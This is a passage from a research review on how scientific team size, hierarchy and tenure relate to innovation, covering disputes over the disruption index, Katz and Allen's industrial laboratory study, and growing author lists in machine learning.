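A paper's disruption score also depends on how many references it includes. Suppose the paper that scored 0.2 had also cited a famous paper. Of the 30 later papers that cited the original paper but none of its other references, 15 also cite the famous one, as do 900 papers not counted before. *F* falls to 15, *B* rises to 25 and *R* rises to 960. The score drops from 0.2 to −0.01, although the research is the same.

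This matters because larger teams cite more references, and reference lists have grown over time. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*) report that the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. They tested the effect of reference counts on disruption scores by comparing ordinary *PNAS* articles with those in PNAS Plus, an online format for longer articles. The PNAS Plus articles had 39% more references and scores closer to zero, and the number of references accounted for the whole difference.

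Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, allowing for the numbers of references and citations. Teams of 25 were only 0.09 standard deviations more disruptive than teams of two. Petersen and colleagues also objected to Wu and colleagues' use of percentiles. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny difference in score can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

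In reply, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) pointed out in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that Petersen and colleagues had counted only the citations from a paper's first five years. Small teams' papers often take longer to attract attention. Using the same regression, Lin and colleagues also found that larger teams were more disruptive over five years, but that smaller teams were more disruptive when citations were counted over ten years or more.

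That reply is weaker than it looks because the five-year result came from papers published in 2015 and the 25-year result from papers published in 1995. The reversal could therefore reflect changes in science or in the database. Lin and colleagues report the same reversal among papers from 2005, using five and twenty years of citations, but their citation data ended in 2020, so they can't have had twenty years of citations for those papers.

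Huang and Xie also tested the effect of reference lists by randomly deleting references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Before the deletions, disruption fell with team size whether they counted citations over two years or thirty. Afterwards, it rose with team size in every case, so a short citation period can't explain the reversal. Random deletion is a crude correction, though, because it also removes some of the sources a paper really built on.

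Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Across six sets of prize-winning and other celebrated papers, the new index ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 26% to 79% for the original index.

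But the new index also favours papers that receive many citations. Suppose 90 later papers cite one of a paper's references, and none cite both the reference and the paper. If 10 other papers cite the paper, its score against that reference is 0.1, and if 90 do, its score is 0.5. Celebrated papers and papers by large teams both tend to be highly cited, so popularity may explain part of both results.

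The direction of the relation is unsettled, because Lin and colleagues' regressions, which also control for the number of references, give the opposite result over ten years or more. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether as a measure of innovation in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

The dispute directly affects one of Xu and colleagues' six results. They did not control for the number of references. If hierarchical teams cite more references than flat teams of the same size, they will appear to develop existing ideas more, even if their work is just as original. The results for novelty, output and citations do not use the index, so this objection does not apply to them.

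### Papers with missing references

If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked 100 such papers and found that 93 did have references in the original document. Records without references are more common among older papers, and Holst and colleagues argued that these records produced most of the apparent decline in disruption since 1945 that Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in 2023.

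That argument is about changes over time, but missing references could also distort comparisons of team size. Older papers have fewer authors on average, so errors in their records would make small teams look more disruptive.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains without these papers. In the critics' preferred database, average disruption still fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Park and colleagues also found that about 20% of the critics' papers that they could check were not research. The sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides, which actually have no references.

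*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. By then, the critics claimed in their title only that the errors "can partially drive" the decline, according to VUB (2026), the Brussels university where most of them work. The remaining decline could still come from longer reference lists, because excluding papers without references does not correct for them.

Missing references probably don't explain the disputed result for team size. In one analysis, Lin and colleagues used only papers with at least five references and still found that large teams were less disruptive over longer periods.

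### Sharing the ideas or sharing the leadership

*Do more heads imply better performance?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition of leadership and found the opposite of Xu and colleagues' result for disruption. The study examined 141,550 papers from PLOS journals and counted as leaders only the authors who had "conceived and designed the experiments". On average, 54% of a paper's authors met this definition.

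Papers were less disruptive when more of their authors had helped to conceive them. Zhao and colleagues matched 4,186 papers conceived by more than 80% of their authors with 4,186 similar papers conceived by no more than 20%. The first group ranked about 5 percentile points lower for disruption. Citations were highest when about 70% of authors had helped to conceive the study, but Zhao and colleagues estimated that such a paper would receive only about 2% more citations than one on which 30% had done so.

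Several differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. Xu and colleagues also counted people who wrote, supervised or interpreted, and estimated most of their L-ratios. Zhao and colleagues used only reported contributions and controlled for the number of references. Sharing the writing and interpretation may help a team, while designing a study by committee may make it more cautious, but neither study tested this. The results do not support a general rule that every member should help to design every project.

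### Hierarchical teams in East Asia

*Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, April 2026) compared the L-ratios of 150,817 papers from PLOS journals and *PNAS*. Hierarchical teams wrote 45.0% of the papers from China, 39.7% from South Korea, 36.2% from Japan and 20.6% from the rest of the world. The study's full title uses the word "dominate" to describe such teams in East Asian science, although they wrote fewer than half of the papers even in China.

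East Asian teams had L-ratios 0.197 lower than those of other teams. They are also larger on average, but size explains little of the gap, which was still 0.166 after Liu and colleagues allowed for it. Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations: greater acceptance of unequal power, as measured by international surveys, and the choices of national funding agencies. The evidence on funding is partly circular, because they measured each agency's influence by the share of hierarchical teams among the papers it had funded. Authors in different countries may also fill in contribution statements differently. A custom of listing only the PI and the first author as writers would make a country's teams look more hierarchical than they are.

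Liu and colleagues suggest that hierarchy may limit disruptive research in East Asia. They rely on Xu and colleagues' results for this and did not measure whether East Asian teams were less innovative.

The study also raises doubts about the L-ratio itself. Outside East Asia, about half of the papers had an L-ratio above 0.75 and only a fifth had one below 0.5, which implies an average of at least 0.52. Xu and colleagues used the same definition but reported averages of 0.43 for *PLOS ONE* and 0.45 for *PNAS*. Zhao and colleagues found a higher share for conceiving and designing experiments alone than Xu and colleagues found for all leading tasks combined.

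The trends also conflict. Xu and colleagues estimated that the share of hierarchical teams rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015, but Liu and colleagues found that teams became flatter between 2009 and 2016. The researchers probably processed the statements differently, so an L-ratio of 0.5 in one study may not mean the same as 0.5 in another.

### Whether flat teams cause novel work

Comparing papers by the same author on different teams controls for lasting differences between people, but not for differences between their projects. A scientist might explore a speculative idea with two colleagues as equals and run a large clinical study with a strict division of labour. The speculative paper would probably be more novel whoever led it.

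Suppose that scientists carry out 100 speculative projects and 100 routine ones. Whatever the team's structure, 40% of the speculative projects and 5% of the routine ones lead to novel papers. If flat teams take on 80 of the speculative projects and 20 of the routine ones, they produce 33 novel papers. Hierarchical teams, with the other 100 projects, produce 12. Flat teams then produce nearly three times as many novel papers, although making a team flatter would not increase the number it produces.

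A paper's result could also affect its team's structure. A surprising result may require more people to interpret it and rewrite the paper. This would raise the L-ratio after the discovery, because authors write their contribution statements at the end of a project.

Xu and colleagues also report that Nobel laureates were 42.4% more likely than other scientists to have published their first paper with a flat team. This is weak evidence that flat teams train better scientists, because most laureates started their careers decades ago, when flat teams were more common by the same paper's estimates.

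Even if flat author teams cause more novel work, the L-ratio does not measure how a PI runs a group. A PI who dictates every detail of twelve students' projects could publish twelve papers with two authors each, all with an L-ratio of 1. But if eight colleagues, none in charge of the others, each led one paper a year and did supporting work on the other seven papers, every paper would have an L-ratio of 0.125, the lowest possible for eight authors. To learn how a group works from its papers, researchers would need to combine all of them and see whether the same people always lead.

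### What hierarchy does well

Hierarchical teams have some advantages in these data. Their leading authors publish more and their papers attract citations sooner, which helps a PI who must soon apply for another grant. Xu and colleagues accept that hierarchy may sometimes be the most efficient way to divide work, and cite research finding that it speeds up communication from the top. Hierarchy also suits developing existing ideas, such as confirming a theory or making a rough method reliable.

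Hierarchical teams mainly disadvantage supporting authors, who publish less and get less practice at leading. Hierarchy may also discourage people from questioning bad decisions. Xu and colleagues cite a mountaineering study by Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky that linked hierarchical cultural values to both success and more deaths.

Following a prominent leader may also narrow the range of ideas. *Don't follow the leader* (Kelty, Baten and colleagues, 2023) studied physicists who often cited one of 303 "superstars", the most cited 0.1% of authors by one common measure. Those who cited a superstar most received about 40% more citations per paper than those who cited one least, but their papers were about 8% more similar to one another. These physicists did not necessarily work for the superstar, and people who choose the same subject will naturally cite the same leader and write similar papers.

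A PI can choose a different structure for each project. A hierarchical team seems a reasonable choice when the question is settled and the work divides easily, and a flat one when the group is still deciding what to ask. None of these researchers randomly assigned similar projects to flat and hierarchical teams, so this advice rests more on plausible reasoning than on measured effects.

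## Field studies of project teams in industrial laboratories

Companies assign people to projects, so a researcher studying an industrial laboratory can get a full list of each team's members, including those who never publish. Several field studies have used such lists to examine how a team's performance depends on how long its members have worked together and whom they talk to. These studies contain little evidence about the best team size, but are more useful for deciding whether a team should keep the same people for years or regularly replace some of them.

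### Fifty teams in one laboratory

*An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) examines the R&D site of a large American corporation, whose projects included fibres and urethanes. The site's 345 engineers and scientists each belonged to just one of 61 project teams, which had 3 to 15 members. Complete data were available for 50 teams. *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980) analyses the same teams in more detail. Both papers appeared in journals in 1982.

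On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, each professional listed everyone they had talked to about work and how many times. They left out social conversations and written messages. The response rate was 93%, and both people reported the contact in 68% of the conversations inside the laboratory. People recalling a single day probably make fewer mistakes than supervisors who estimate their hours over a year.

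Seven department managers and two laboratory directors used a seven-point scale to rate the technical performance of the projects they knew well. Their criteria included schedule, budget, innovativeness and cooperation with other parts of the company. Projects received an average of 4.7 ratings each, and the managers largely agreed.

Katz and Allen measured how long a team had been together by averaging the time each member had spent on the project. This average, the team's mean tenure, can be much shorter than the project's age. Katz mentions an electronics company that had been developing a flat television tube for more than 25 years, though the team's members had worked on it for an average of only 2.3 years.

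### How performance varied with time together

The table gives Katz and Allen's results, with ten teams in each row.

| Mean tenure (years) | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 | 4.29 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 | 4.89 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 | 4.87 | 0.70 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 | 4.82 | 0.59 |
| 5 or more | 4.07 | 0.52 |

Teams in the middle three rows were rated about 0.8 points higher on average than the longest-standing teams, a gap about as large as the standard deviation across all 50 teams. None of the ten longest-standing teams was among the laboratory's better performers. New teams also had lower ratings on average, but their ratings varied the most.

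*Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), the published version, describes a rise up to 1.5 years, a steady period and a noticeable decline by five years. This describes the table better than a peak at a particular age. But the evidence for a decline is weaker than the table suggests, because Katz chose the dividing lines partly by looking at a plot of the same data, and ordinary significance tests assume that the researcher chose them beforehand.

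Katz and Allen also smoothed the ratings by averaging each team's rating with those of teams of similar tenure. They then fitted the formula

performance = 4.89 × *X*^0.27 × *e*^(−0.10*X*)

where *X* is mean tenure in years. The curve peaks at 0.27/0.10, or 2.7 years, and accounts for more than 80% of the variation in the smoothed ratings. But smoothing removes most of the differences between individual teams, so many curves would fit well. When Katz fitted a quadratic curve to the original ratings, it accounted for only about 8% of the variation.

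Katz and Allen interpreted the first part of the formula, which rises with tenure, as the benefit of learning to work together, and the second part as a decay that begins as soon as the team forms. Both processes depend only on tenure, so the data cannot separate them, and the division comes from the choice of formula. The formula also gives a brand-new team a performance of zero, which is below the lowest possible rating.

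In *Mysteries of NIH Syndrome*, Takahashi and Inamizu (2012) object that Katz and Allen smoothed a scatter of points with no clear trend and chose the curve's intercept arbitrarily. In a Japanese study of patent inventors, Inuzuka (2009) also found serious faults in the method and concluded that nobody had proved the syndrome exists. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare nevertheless plot the smoothed ratings.

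Earlier studies offer some support, since they also found that performance rose and then fell with tenure. According to Katz, Herbert Shepard found a peak at 16 months in a small sample in 1956, and C. G. Smith found one at three to four years among 49 groups at an oil company in 1970. Katz puts the peak in Pelz and Andrews's *Scientists in organizations* (revised edition, 1976; first published 1966) at just under four years, though Katz and Allen had put it at four or five. The repeated decline is more persuasive than any single peak, and the peaks vary too much to give a leader a rule for when to change a team.

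### Which conversations declined

Katz found that three kinds of communication varied significantly with tenure: conversations within the team, with other divisions such as marketing and manufacturing, and with professionals outside the company. All three were lower in the longest-standing teams. Contact with the rest of the department, with other departments in the laboratory and with suppliers did not differ strongly with tenure.

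The decline in communication within teams surprised Katz and Allen, who had predicted that members would talk to each other more as they lost touch with outsiders. In the later paper, Katz presents the decline as expected, because people who know each other's roles have less to discuss. This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result.

How much engineers communicated depended more on their team's mean tenure than on their own. Engineers with less than five years on a long-standing team communicated roughly as little as its veterans, while veterans on newer teams communicated roughly as much as their newer colleagues. This result gives reason to doubt Katz's suggestion that adding new members should keep a team from becoming isolated, because newcomers may adopt the team's habits instead of changing them.

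### Outside knowledge and the kind of work

Allen's earlier research helps explain why conversation matters so much to engineers. The engineers he studied got few of their new ideas from technical literature and most of the rest from other people. Scientists mainly produce papers, which others can read, but engineers often produce devices or processes that others can understand only when someone explains how they came about.

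Allen also found that the chance that two engineers discuss work in a given week falls steeply as the distance between their desks grows to roughly 30 metres. Managers tend to seat people who work together near each other, so distance may not cause all of this decline.

Outside knowledge often reaches a development team through a few people whom Allen called gatekeepers. They follow work elsewhere and translate it into terms their colleagues can use. Their colleagues may struggle to do this themselves because each company defines its technical problems in its own way.

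Michael Tushman, working with Katz, Allen and others, found that the most useful communication pattern depends on the task. Research teams did better when all their members had frequent contact with outside professionals. Development teams showed no measurable benefit from such contact, and sometimes did worse with more of it. They did better when they talked more with marketing and manufacturing. The evidence is less consistent for technical service teams (those improving existing products and processes). Katz and Allen say that outside professional contact helped these teams, but Katz later wrote that managers can keep them informed.

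Katz and Allen therefore looked at the three kinds of work separately. The table covers the 30 teams with a mean tenure of at least 2.5 years. The last column shows the correlation after controlling for the relevant kind of contact.

| Type of project | Teams | Contact that declined | Correlation between tenure and performance | After allowing for that contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 6 | Outside professionals | −0.62 | Too few teams |
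| Development | 12 | Other company divisions | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Technical service | 12 | Other team members | −0.44 | −0.20 |

These results fit the idea that long-standing teams performed worse because they lost the contacts they most needed. But a correlation of −0.39 among 12 teams is compatible with a true value from about −0.8 to 0.2, so the fall to −0.20 is only weak evidence for that explanation.

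Katz's second test, with all 50 teams, is also inconclusive about whether tenure affects performance apart from communication. After allowing for communication, tenure no longer significantly predicted performance in any of the three kinds of work. Among the 17 technical service teams, adding tenure raised the share of variation explained from 14% to 31%, but in such a small sample, adding two irrelevant variables would raise it by about 13 percentage points on average.

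### "Not invented here" and rival explanations

Engineers use "not invented here" for a team's belief that outsiders can't have produced anything it needs. Katz and Allen argued that members who work together for years settle into routines, come to share the same views and stop looking for ideas that might disrupt either. Takahashi and Inamizu point out that Katz and Allen used the phrase differently, for a decline in performance as members' time together increased. Katz and Allen did not measure what team members thought of outside ideas.

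Teams with a longer mean tenure also had older members, but time on the team seems to matter more for performance than age. Among the 30 teams, the correlation between age and performance was −0.28, and it shrank to −0.08 after Katz and Allen allowed for tenure. The correlation between tenure and performance fell from −0.39 to −0.28 after they allowed for age. The tenure correlation that remained is not significant at the usual 5% level.

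Katz found no sign in education, reports written or journals read that managers had left weaker engineers on the same projects for years, which was another possible explanation. Five years later, the company had promoted about 13% of engineers from the longest-standing teams to higher management, compared with about 15% from teams of medium tenure. On a separate technical career ladder, the shares were 19% and 12% respectively. Promotions also reward seniority, but these figures make a large difference in ability unlikely.

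Differences between projects are harder to rule out. Suppose a laboratory starts with 20 promising projects and 20 poor ones, and each year 30% of the remaining promising projects finish but only 10% of the poor ones do. After five years, about three promising projects and twelve poor ones remain. The surviving teams look worse than the original set, although none of them has deteriorated. Katz thought most projects at the site were long-term, which would reduce this problem, but could not control for how far each had progressed. However, members of long-standing and newer teams reported similar rates of change in their technology and similar dependence on other parts of the company.

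When the managers rated the teams, one of the things they considered was cooperation with other parts of the organisation. A team that talked to marketing more could get a higher rating partly for that reason, even if its technical work was no better. The managers are unlikely to have been prejudiced against old teams, because Katz had not told them the purpose of the study and they could not easily say which teams had been together longest.

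Members of a failing project may also have less to discuss, and outsiders may have less reason to call them. Katz accepts that performance can affect communication, but cites other research that followed teams over time and found effects in the expected direction. The 50-team study observed each team only once, so it cannot show whether communication declines before performance does. Following teams for several years would show this, and randomly moving some members between teams would be an even better test.

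### Freedom and coordination

Pelz and Andrews surveyed scientists in industry, government and universities and found that the more effective ones valued the freedom to follow their own ideas but let several other people influence their work. This suggests that a leader can give people considerable freedom without leaving them to work alone. But managers may give more freedom to scientists who have already done well, so the survey can't show how much the freedom itself improves performance.

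*Creativity in the R&D Laboratory*, a report from the Center for Creative Leadership, draws on interviews with 120 R&D scientists. They named freedom, especially freedom to decide how to reach a project's goals, as one of the main things that had helped them to be creative. A leader could therefore choose the question and leave the method to the team. Interviews probably overstate the importance of freedom, because people explaining a success may remember their own freedom more readily than a manager's help.

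*Autonomy, Gratification and R & D Outputs* (1974) reported a smaller comparison of 32 scientists who each worked alone on a project. Development scientists with more autonomy were more satisfied with their work and got on better with others, but research scientists showed no such difference. These results do not show whether autonomy increased output, and they come from projects that required no coordination with teammates.

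### Company, programme and team size in drug research

Economists who study returns to scale in industry usually compare units much larger than a project team. A drug company may run many research programmes, each with several project teams. It can expand by starting programmes, adding teams to them or adding members to each team, and these changes may have different effects.

Henderson and Cockburn (1993), in *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, used internal records from ten major drug companies to separate the effect of company size from that of programme size. They found no increasing returns at either level, so doubling a programme did not more than double its output. They did find that programmes benefited from being part of a larger and more varied research effort, where they could share fixed costs, use each other's knowledge and make better use of discoveries from elsewhere.

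*Scale, Scope, and Spillovers* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1996), the journal version, puts more emphasis on the benefits of size and reports that larger research efforts are more productive. The two versions are compatible if the gain comes from having many programmes in the same organisation rather than from making each one bigger. A chemist who solves a problem for a heart drug may help a colleague working on a cancer drug, even if each works in a team of five.

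This is not evidence that the heart-drug team should grow from five members to ten. The output measure, important patents, also leaves out much of what such teams do. The closest university parallel is probably a department where several small groups share equipment and talk to each other. It could gain some of the advantages of scale without any PI supervising more people.

### Fresh and long-lived author teams

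More recent research on team age mostly uses publication records, which cover far more teams than one company's laboratory but do not record conversations. In *Freshness, Persistence and Success of Scientific Teams*, Boekhout, Heemskerk and colleagues (2025) searched 25.2 million publications spanning 13 years for sets of authors who kept publishing together. They identified about 10.2 million such teams, which lasted 4.37 years on average.

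A paper's chance of being among the most cited 1% in its field and year fell continuously after a team's second year, no matter how long the team lasted. Even in their last year, persistent teams were more likely than average to produce such a paper. In Katz and Allen's laboratory, by contrast, ratings stayed steady until nearly five years. But the two studies count a team's years from different points, because the first joint paper often appears a year or more after people start working together.

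Boekhout and colleagues argue that teams persist because they succeed early. This alone could produce a decline in the share of a team's papers that are highly cited. Suppose every paper has a 2% chance of becoming highly cited, and teams are twice as likely to continue if their first paper is highly cited. About 4% of the continuing teams' first papers will then be highly cited, compared with 2% of their later ones, even though the teams' abilities have not changed. The decline is therefore weak evidence that a team should disband after two years.

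Teams whose members also collaborated with people outside the team had more highly cited papers than closed teams, up to a point. New teams that included experienced partnerships tended to succeed earlier, and teams that added new collaborations later tended to remain successful. Boekhout and colleagues advise researchers whose joint work has not succeeded after a few years to look for new collaborators but keep some of the old ones. More successful people also attract more offers to collaborate, which would produce some of the same pattern.

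Physics papers show a similar link between new colleagues and originality. In 482,566 papers published in American Physical Society journals between 1893 and 2010, disruption scores rose with freshness, the share of authors who had never published with anyone else on the team. New people seemed to matter more than new pairings of people who had already published with others on the team. Citation counts did not differ significantly between fresh and old teams after adjusting for how much the authors had published before.

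Freshness might also help explain why larger author teams score lower on disruption. In these physics papers, 54% of two-author teams were completely fresh, but only 4.6% of eight-author teams were. Among completely fresh teams, disruption rose with size. However, a novel idea may be the reason a fresh team forms, rather than its result, if it leads someone to seek new colleagues. The disputes over the disruption index also apply to this result.

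Boekhout and colleagues found that teams linked to more institutions, cities and countries tended to have more highly cited papers, but that the gains levelled off or reversed as these numbers grew. After adjusting for team size, they found no further gain once the average distance between members exceeded a few hundred kilometres. They used the addresses on papers, so these figures do not show how often members met or whether they worked remotely.

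### Turnover in academic groups

Academic groups rarely keep all their members long enough to match the oldest teams in Katz and Allen's study. If trainees stay for five years and arrive at regular intervals, their average time in the group is about two and a half years. Two-year postdocs would average one year, which falls in the range where new industrial teams received lower ratings. Universities may therefore lose people before they become fully effective more often than they keep them too long.

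A long-serving PI raises a group's mean tenure, and the effect is larger in a small group. If the PI has led the group for 20 years and the trainees average 2.5 years, the mean is 4.3 years with nine trainees and 6.9 years with three. The smaller group would be among the oldest teams in the industrial study, even though its trainees are just as new. The five-year figure is therefore unsuitable for averages that include a long-serving PI.

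Regular turnover also does not guarantee new ideas. A group can be as closed as a permanent team if every new student takes over a project the PI has already defined, uses the group's existing methods and talks mainly to other members. Katz found that newcomers communicated like the rest of their team, which makes this a realistic concern.

Research teams in industry did better when all their members talked to outside professionals. Since academic groups mostly do research, a PI could send students to conferences and encourage them to discuss problems with other groups, instead of acting as the group's only gatekeeper. This would also give trainees some help that does not depend on how much time the PI has.

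## Author lists and large teams in machine learning

Katz and Allen could count everyone on a project because they had access to a company's staff. AI companies rarely publish records of who worked on a project, but many publish model reports with long author lists, a few of which contain thousands of names. These lists, and the much shorter ones on conference papers, are the main public evidence about team size in machine learning, the field closest to alignment research.

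### Growth in authors per paper

Author lists in computer science were growing long before the current AI boom. Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019), in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*, found that papers from conferences sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) averaged 3.4 authors in 2012. In natural language processing, the average rose from 2.53 in 2000 to 3.45 in 2020 and 4.32 in 2024, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025). The average at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

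The newest large count, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026), covers AI papers on arXiv, the field's main preprint server. The average number of authors per paper rose every year, from 4.38 in 2021 to 5.55 in 2025.

A few very long author lists can raise the average, so the median is a better guide to the typical paper. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025) gives both, and the table shows its figures for papers accepted as posters, which are most of the papers at each conference.

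| Conference | Years covered | Mean authors | Median authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 2013–2026 | 5.01 | 4 |
| ICML | 2013–2025 | 4.53 | 4 |
| NeurIPS | 1987–2025 | 4.47 | 4 |

These figures combine many years, so they are probably too low for a typical paper today. Papers accepted at ICML in 2026 have between 1 and 59 authors, according to a list on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The first 29 papers on the list, in order of submission, have a median of five authors and a mean of 5.4. Because this sample is small, the mean for the whole conference could be from about 4.4 to 6.5.

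Only one of those 29 papers has a single author, and 29 papers are too few to estimate the share reliably. Across all subjects on arXiv, including mathematics and physics, the share of papers with one author fell from 20.58% in 2015 to 10.91% in 2024, according to *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026). It then rose to 11.21% in 2025 and 12.99% in the first months of 2026.

### Model reports with hundreds or thousands of authors

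Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025) has more than 3,000 authors. The initials of the first 43 spell out a message about the model, so those names are not ordered by contribution.

Other companies give more information. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) names more than 500 people in two groups. "Core contributors" worked on the model for at least two thirds of the project, and "contributors" for at least a fifth. The Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists about 200 people under research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is more detailed still. It names the people who led work on particular problems, such as sourcing data and detecting hardware faults, and has separate lists for evaluation, safety and deployment. Many people appear in more than one list.

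These lists show how many kinds of work go into a large model. Some people collect and clean the training data, while others keep thousands of chips running for months, test the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests, or manage the teams. On a university paper, many of them would appear only in the acknowledgements, if at all.

The length of an author list is a poor measure of labour. Google's list is about fifteen times as long as DeepSeek's, but that doesn't mean Gemini 2.5 took fifteen times as much work. A company that credits anyone who helped will have a longer list than one that requires months of work, even if both employ the same number of people. Meta's rule gives some indication of time, but a "contributor" could have spent anywhere from a fifth to almost two thirds of the project working on it.

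### Influential papers by small teams

Many of the ideas behind these models came from much smaller teams. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) had eight authors and introduced the transformer, the design that most large language models use. It is the most cited paper in *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis*, with 184,033 citations. The paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, had 31 authors and has 47,439 citations in the same source, while *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* had two authors and has 45,209.

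Recent prizewinning papers also have author lists of ordinary length. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025 and chose seven as best papers or runners-up (NeurIPS, 2025). Those seven had 3 to 13 authors, with a median of five.

These examples do not show that small teams are generally better, because thousands of other papers by small teams had little influence. They also do not settle the dispute over whether small teams produce more disruptive work. Small and large teams often do different jobs. Two people can invent a method that others copy, but they could not have gathered the data for Gemini 2.5, trained it and tested it. Small teams also depend on software, data and trained models that larger teams have built.

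### Why author lists have grown

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations: experiments cost more, the engineering has become more specialised, researchers share credit more widely, professors have more students, and people are under more pressure to publish. All five could be true at once, and the evidence only partly distinguishes between them.

Author lists grew fastest in companies, which train the largest models, as we would expect if expensive experiments were the main cause. In Maganur and Kejriwal's data, the average for papers written only by company researchers rose by 67% between 2021 and 2025, from 4.63 authors to 7.73. For papers written only by academics, it rose by 24%, from 3.84 to 4.77.

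A small number of very long lists may account for much of the difference. The standard deviation for company papers, calculated from the published standard errors, rose from about 3 authors to about 24. With 2,594 company papers in 2025, a single report with 1,000 authors would raise the average by nearly 0.4. The number of authors on a typical company paper may therefore have grown much less than the average. Maganur and Kejriwal also had to leave more than a third of the 2025 papers unclassified.

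The cost of training models cannot explain all of the growth in author lists. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) found that they had grown since 2000 in every field it examined, and most of those fields do not train large models.

Sharing credit more widely should affect the number of papers per person differently from an increase in the work each paper requires. Suppose four researchers each write one paper a year alone. If they start adding one another's names to all four papers, each paper has four authors and each person appears on four papers. But if a paper comes to require a year's work from all four people, each person appears on only one. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding figures for computer science preprints. Fractional output divides each paper equally among its authors.

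| | Authors per paper | Papers per author per year | Fractional output per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example: working alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adding one another's names | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Each paper needs all four | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Computer science, 2010–2012 | 2.64 | 1.54 | 0.58 |
| Computer science, 2023–2025 | 4.75 | 2.36 | 0.50 |

The real figures are closer to the pattern of adding names. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the growth in authors per paper comes from people appearing on more papers, and the other quarter from lower fractional output. This is evidence against the idea that papers simply take much more labour than before, but generous credit and real specialisation could both produce these figures. If the four researchers divided every paper between a theorist, a programmer, a statistician and a writer, they would also appear on four papers each, and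 all of them would have earned their place.

Larger student groups are a plausible cause of longer author lists. Blackburn and colleagues noted that the number of graduate students in computer science was growing faster than the number of faculty. But larger groups lengthen author lists only if the additional students work on one another's projects. A professor who goes from five students to ten could instead publish twice as many papers with the same number of authors on each.

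The evidence on pressure to publish is mixed. Li and colleagues found that people who posted computer science preprints in both 2021 and 2025 raised their fractional output by 41%. Increasing pressure could explain this, but so could better tools and growing experience. Newcomers produced much less, so the average for all authors hardly changed. Pressure may also encourage researchers to join more projects in return for authorship. At ICLR, accepted posters averaged 5.01 authors and rejected papers 4.46, so authors might believe that adding colleagues improves their chances. But better-funded groups probably have both more authors and better experiments.

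Contribution statements could help to show whether longer author lists result from specialisation or from wider credit. Specialisation would be the better explanation if authors' tasks became narrower while each still did substantial work, and wider credit would be the better one if more authors had only commented on a draft. Statements that list tasks without hours would still leave some doubt about how much work each author did.

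### Scientists who use AI tools

AI tools could reverse the growth in author lists by doing work that used to need another person. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*) compared papers that used AI methods with papers that did not. The study covered 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025, and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI.

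| Average number of scientists on a paper | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior (had not yet led a project) | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established (had led at least one) | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |
| All | 6.90 | 5.57 | −19% |

Junior scientists accounted for about two thirds of the difference, although they made up less than half of the teams. The two sets of papers may describe different kinds of work, so this does not necessarily mean that AI replaces junior researchers. A geologist who analyzes existing satellite images needs fewer helpers than one who collects rock samples, with or without AI. Most of the period also predates large language models, and the most common methods included older statistical techniques that cannot write code or draft a paper. Hao and colleagues left out computer science, so their figures do not describe machine learning teams.

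The number of junior scientists on each paper can also fall without the number under each leader falling. A leader who used to publish two papers a year with three junior authors each, and now publishes four with two each, has gone from six junior author places a year to eight. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, though more productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt it.

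Junior scientists who used AI were also more likely to later lead a project, and were expected to do so 1.37 years sooner. The evidence that they were more likely to lead is weak in some disciplines, and ambitious trainees may be more likely to learn new methods. Still, these results do not suggest that using AI harms the junior scientists who remain on teams.

### Whether coding agents are shrinking machine learning teams

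More recent data suggest that some researchers now need fewer co-authors. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) used an index of more than 300 million works in 26 fields and found that the share of papers with one author, after falling for decades, stopped falling or began to rise after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In computer science, the yearly trend shifted upwards by about 1.7 percentage points. It hardly changed in chemistry and physics, where many projects depend on laboratory work or large instruments.

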